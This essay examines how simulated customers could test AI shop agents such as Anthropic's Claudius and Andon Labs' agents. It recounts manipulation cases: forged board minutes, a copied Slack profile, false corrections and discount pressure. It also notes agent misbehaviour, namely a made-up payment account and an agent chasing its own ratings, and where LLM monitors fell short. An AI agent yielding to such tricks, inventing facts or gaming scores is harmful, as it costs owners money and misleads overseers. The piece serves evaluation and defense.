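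The standard makes sense for a test like τ-bench, which compares the final database with one correct result, because a customer who is free to invent goals can make any fixed result wrong. But the problem lies in the scoring. A designer could let the customer improvise and check only for outcomes that no owner would want, such as a sale below cost or an unplanned change of chief executive. UserLM-8b, the model trained on real users' messages, already generates demands that nobody assigned to it.

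The designer would still have to choose those outcomes carefully, because a check that looked only for discounts would miss other giveaways. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the customer who offered Andon Market a video in exchange for a discount got a free sweatshirt.

Jokes that spread among customers are harder to simulate. A simulated customer can ask for a tungsten cube as easily as a real customer can, and one such request is enough to test whether the agent quotes a price without checking the cost. But the real request started a trend because other employees saw the cube, wanted one and were willing to pay for it, while a simulated customer asks only for what its instructions mention. A designer could script 30 more orders, but that number would be a guess, and the simulation can't test whether it is realistic.

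Simulated users can now be difficult. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls their usual agreeableness "benevolence bias" and cites newer ones that act with malicious intent, manipulate the agent emotionally or keep insisting. Those in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) ask for things the agent can't provide, digress into their own interests and send half-finished messages. They still pursue the goal they were given, so they can reproduce a tiresome customer better than an inventive one.

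### Time, crowds and boredom

The cost of a conversation grows faster than its length because the agent normally rereads all of it before each reply. If each exchange adds 100 words, the agent reads 3,600 words in total over 8 exchanges. Over 140, the number of messages Katherine Long needed to convince Claudius it was Soviet, it reads 987,000, about 274 times as much for a conversation 17.5 times as long. Developers can lower the cost by storing or shortening the history, but shortening it changes what the agent remembers, which may be what the test is meant to measure.

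Customers also have to come back to keep up pressure over days. *UserArena* (2026), a test of simulated shoppers, compares its data with two other collections of real shopping behaviour, both covering single sessions. Its own cross-session data follow 5,768 people through 59,378 sessions, about ten each. Those records could show how often shoppers return and what they do next, but not how a person comes back with a more convincing lie, because they only cover people who were shopping.

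Cost is a weak reason for leaving groups of customers out of a simulation. In τ-bench, each customer talks to the agent alone, but a designer could put 20 simulated customers in a shared channel where each sees what the others obtained. That would have tested the conditions under which Ben improved on Mark's deal. It was foreseeable that customers would share what they learned well before the office machines had trouble. A man who had bargained down the price of a mattress with a chatbot called Nibble told Fortune (2024) that he expected people to start sharing guides on how to get the best price.

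Simulated customers don't get bored, and those tested by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues sent more messages than real people did. When the team deliberately cut some of the simulated conversations short, none of its measures of overall behaviour detected the fault. Some scores even rose, because stopping early made the simulated users look more like real people.

A designer can simulate customers losing interest by lowering the number of attempts each week, but Anthropic published no count of attempts from which to set the rate. For many purposes it is better to leave boredom out, because if simulated customers ask for discounts as often in December as in June, the designer can tell whether the agent has improved. A forecast of what a shop will lose over a year should include boredom.

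### Names, papers and corrections

Some of the knowledge that people used against the agents was public. A language model's training data may well cover the Onion Futures Act, and a designer could prompt the model to look for trades that are legal for most goods but not for onions. But the model would have to be told who works in a newsroom, which employees could plausibly sit on a board, and whom the agent has learned to trust. A designer can collect these facts for one office, but has to update them when people leave and collect them again for the next office.

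A simulated customer could forge documents too, if the test let it attach files. According to Stern's account in To Vima, the board document looked very official and was "obviously AI-generated". If she is right, a language model wrote it, and a person thought of the board coup and handed over the document.

*EgoBench* (2026) describes simulated users as still mainly text-based, with interaction flows that designers define in advance. *τ²-Bench* is one exception. Its simulated users can use tools to act on the test environment as well as talk, as *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so a designer could add a tool for opening a Slack account under any name. The test would also need the shop's real Slack connection. If the simulated version gave every user a unique label, the agent would pass and the flaw behind the $5 MacBooks would remain.

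Corrections need even less, since telling a simulated customer to point out that the drink beside the machine is free would reproduce the Coke Zero incident. But researchers have a reason to discourage this kind of help. One of the faults that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues plant in their simulated users is diagnosing the agent's problems and suggesting fixes when the real person would not have, which would make the agent's work too easy.

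In the shops, though, some real people did that. A simulation that leaves out people like the colleague who stopped the onion contract makes an office look more dangerous than it is. It also leaves out a harder test of judgement. Rob Barry's invented compliance rule and the advice about the 25% discount both took the form of corrections. An agent needs to accept good corrections and reject bad ones, and a designer can measure this only by including both kinds.

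### What a simulation could have caught

Simulated customers have some advantages over testing in a real office. Zhou and colleagues found large differences between simulated and real customers, but they still value simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models. A tester can send the same request to an old model and a new one, or to the same model with and without a manager. The second comparison could have shown what Seymour Cash contributed to Anthropic's shop. A simulation also records every attempt, including the failed ones, which the companies left out of their reports. And when an agent emails a university in a simulation, nobody there has to spend time on the message.

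Several field failures would have been easy to find this way. A simulated customer who asks for a discount ten times would have quickly shown that Claudius gave discounts too easily. One who claims an earlier promise would have tested for the $200 trick, and one who asks for an unfamiliar metal object would have tested the pricing. Some failures don't need a difficult customer. Anthropic reports that, for a time, Claudius told people to send their payments to an account it had made up. Any simulated customer who asked how to pay could have revealed this, provided the test checked the account.

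Anthropic defends running a real shop by saying that it is very hard to forecast how agents will behave in the world and that simulations "only get you so far". Andon Labs writes that better foresight could easily have prevented the incident with the copied Slack profile, but that it is difficult to identify every security flaw before deployment.

The record supports Andon Labs' position more than it supports a general claim that nobody could have foreseen these tricks. In 2023, a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar, and less than two years later an office agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for the same price. Fraudsters had been claiming false authority and borrowing identities to deceive people long before that. A designer who spent a few hours listing known tricks would probably have included all of these.

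A list of tricks to test for looks short in hindsight because we know which ones worked. For each of those, a designer in early 2025 could have imagined many that nobody would ever try, and had no way to rank them. The list would also have missed the marks out of ten that a customer persuaded an agent to award, and a confusion between the name of a job and the person holding it. The damage was easier to predict than how customers would cause it. A designer could have predicted that customers would somehow get goods below cost, and a test could have checked for that after every conversation, whatever the customer had talked about.

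That check would have caught the one-dollar Cybertruck, but it wouldn't have shown that the agent had started chasing its own marks. It also works only if a simulated customer finds a way to cause the loss, so a team that tests only the ways on its list will miss any others. The surprises from the shops were therefore most useful as additions to that list, though they don't show that the items already on it were unforeseeable.

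### No failures in 500 conversations

Suppose a team runs 500 independent simulated conversations and the agent never gives anything away. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 conversations is (1 − *p*)^500. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

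If the true failure rate were higher than about 0.6%, 500 conversations without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of conversations gives nearly the same limit. At a rate of 0.6%, a shop with 200 real conversations a day would still see about 30 failures in 25 days, or 5,000 conversations. To bring the limit down to one failure in 5,000, the team would need about 15,000 conversations without a failure.

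Whether 30 failures matter depends on what each one costs. Giving away 30 bags of crisps is a small expense, but 30 deals like Ben's would create credit with a face value of about $1.5 million.

This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. Suppose the 500 conversations come from 50 customer scripts, each run ten times, and whether the agent fails depends almost entirely on the script. Rewording the same request adds little information, so the team has closer to 50 independent tests than 500, and the limit rises to about 5.8%, or 290 failures in 5,000.

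The limit also applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. Suppose one real customer in 100 forges a document, no simulated customer does, and the agent gives in to half the forgers. The shop will see about 25 such failures in 5,000 conversations, and a million more simulated conversations without forgeries would not reveal the problem. Using several different simulators helps a little, because the result is less likely to depend on one model's habits. Zhou and colleagues recommend this but say it can't replace a check with people.

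Real failures also come in clusters. When one customer in a shared channel gets a free drink, the next 20 may ask for one in the same words. The first failure changes the chance of failure with each later customer, which a calculation based on separate conversations can't capture.

### Checking a sample with people

Simulation and real use can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject area and includes easy and hard cases. The tester would report whether the results from people changed the ranking or the main conclusions. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to evaluate it.

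The recommendation is sensible, but the paper doesn't test it as a design, though its data would allow that. Someone could use only the human results from 30 of the 165 tasks and see how often they led to the same conclusions as the full set.

A sample like this can find a large average difference at reasonable cost. About 160 conversations with people and 160 with a simulator would give an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point difference, the gap in their study between people and the most lenient simulator. But those 160 human conversations would probably not include anyone like Long. To look for schemes, a tester would have to let people choose their own goals and perhaps keep some of what they talk the agent into giving them.

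### Replaying what people wrote

Recorded conversations include things real people tried that designers didn't think of, but a recorded customer can't react to a new answer. For example, Barry told Claudius to stop charging after it had already announced a free-for-all. If a newer model had refused to announce one, his message might have made little sense, and the real Barry would have written something else. Andon Labs' copies of running businesses avoid this problem for a single request, but not for a back-and-forth argument.

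In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) used 89 recorded sessions of people working with coding agents to try to build simulated users that could respond to a different agent. Their system extracts what the person wanted, what would satisfy them, and what prompted each request, then writes new replies as the new agent works. For example, if the original user objected because an agent had saved a change too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent does the same.

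*SWE-WhatIf* tested this by replaying each session with one agent told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. A good simulated user should give the second agent an easier time. With *SWE-WhatIf*'s simulated users, the second agent did better in 52 tasks and worse in 23. With a rival method that chooses when to send the user's recorded messages, the difference between the agents could have been due to chance. The rival's simulated users often had no message that fitted, so they accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. In 96% of replays, they let something pass at least once where the real user had stepped in, compared with about 6% for *SWE-WhatIf*.

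The new method had a different weakness. In 52% of its replays, the simulated user asked for extra work that the real person never requested. Compared with a ranking based on real users' sessions, its ranking of five models had only one pair in the wrong order. The rival's published ranking had two, but a difference of one pair is slim evidence that either method is better.

Kim, Wu and Kim state another limit that would affect a shop. Apart from such slips, their simulated user can ask only for what the person asked for in the recording, even if the new agent's answer would have given that person an idea. This may matter little for programmers who want a bug fixed. But it leaves out the most important part of the behaviour of a customer like Ben, who saw an opportunity in the agent's offer to somebody else.

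### Simulators built from field transcripts

With a larger set of transcripts, builders could simulate customers who behave like a whole office instead of one person. They would need to check how good the imitation was, but the usual checks miss many faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users built from real sessions, such as a changed goal, a missing requirement or a habit of favouring one agent. Three existing sets of checks detected six, five and six of the ten. Combined scores were even higher for simulated users told to approve broken work.

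Their own checks detected all ten faults, though it helped that the same people chose the faults and designed the checks. The checks on overall behaviour succeeded when every simulated user had the fault, but when only 10% to 50% of users approved broken work, they did no better than chance at telling that crowd from a sound one. This is a serious problem for anyone simulating a shop, where a few unusual customers can cause most of the damage.

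In a comparison of six simulators with 351 real sessions, no simulator came first on all three measures: ranking agents correctly, behaving like people overall, and staying faithful to the individual. A shop owner would have to decide which mattered most. For finding an agent's weaknesses, reproducing the strangest individuals faithfully is probably more useful than matching average behavior.

Transcripts also belong partly to the people in them. Office messages can reveal money troubles, as when a man told Claudius he had lost his food stamps. Long's forged minutes named colleagues who may have had no part in the scheme, so her consent alone wouldn't cover everyone named in them. A simulated customer built from such material could repeat private details to a new agent and the company that runs it.

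Kim, Wu and Kim took several steps to protect the 16 people who supplied their own sessions for a study. Participants gave informed consent and knew that the material would go to the companies running the models. The researchers removed passwords and identifying details on the participants' own computers, uploaded only the parts they needed, and deleted the sessions and the simulated users afterwards. They also warn that someone could use a model of how a person writes to imitate that person without permission. This is plausible, since participants marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them and another 38% as partly so.

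These protections make the tests less useful in some ways. Removing names from the newsroom transcripts would take out what made the forged board convincing, although an editor could substitute invented names consistently and give the agent a matching staff list. Deleting everything prevents anyone from testing next year's model with the same customers. To keep its transcripts for years, a shop would need customers' consent from the start, and customers who have consented may write more cautiously.

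### Releasing an agent in stages

No matter how good the tests are, a new agent will meet customers unlike any in them. Andon Labs plans to keep having a person approve high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand attempts like the one with the copied profile. This design has better evidence than most of the others, because human approval stopped both the $5 MacBooks and the email to MIT in real use, even though no one had predicted either trick.

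Requiring approval helps only if the approver judges well, and Stern presumably approved the PlayStation. It also can't prevent damage from actions that don't require it. Nobody had to approve it when Claudius cut prices to zero, because Claudius could set its own prices, and the newer version could place orders of up to $80 on its own. A limit on each order does little to prevent losses from many small orders, so an owner would also want a daily limit on total losses and an alert whenever a price falls below cost.

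Andon Labs also used language models to monitor its agents. To save money, it showed each monitor only a short stretch of messages, overlapping with the next, and the monitors often couldn't verify whether an agent was telling the truth. Such short stretches would be poorly suited to spotting an employee who is late for the sixth time, or a story that a customer has built up over a week. The company also gave longer stretches of the history to a more capable model afterwards.

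The other common precaution is to start with a few customers, but this can mislead the owner. In the newsroom, Claudius seemed strict with a handful of people in the channel, then gave everything away after the newspaper let in the rest. An owner who had removed the controls after the quiet start would have done so just before they were needed. Owners should keep the controls while the number of customers grows, and lift them only after the agent has dealt with a full crowd long enough for somebody to have seriously tried to trick it.
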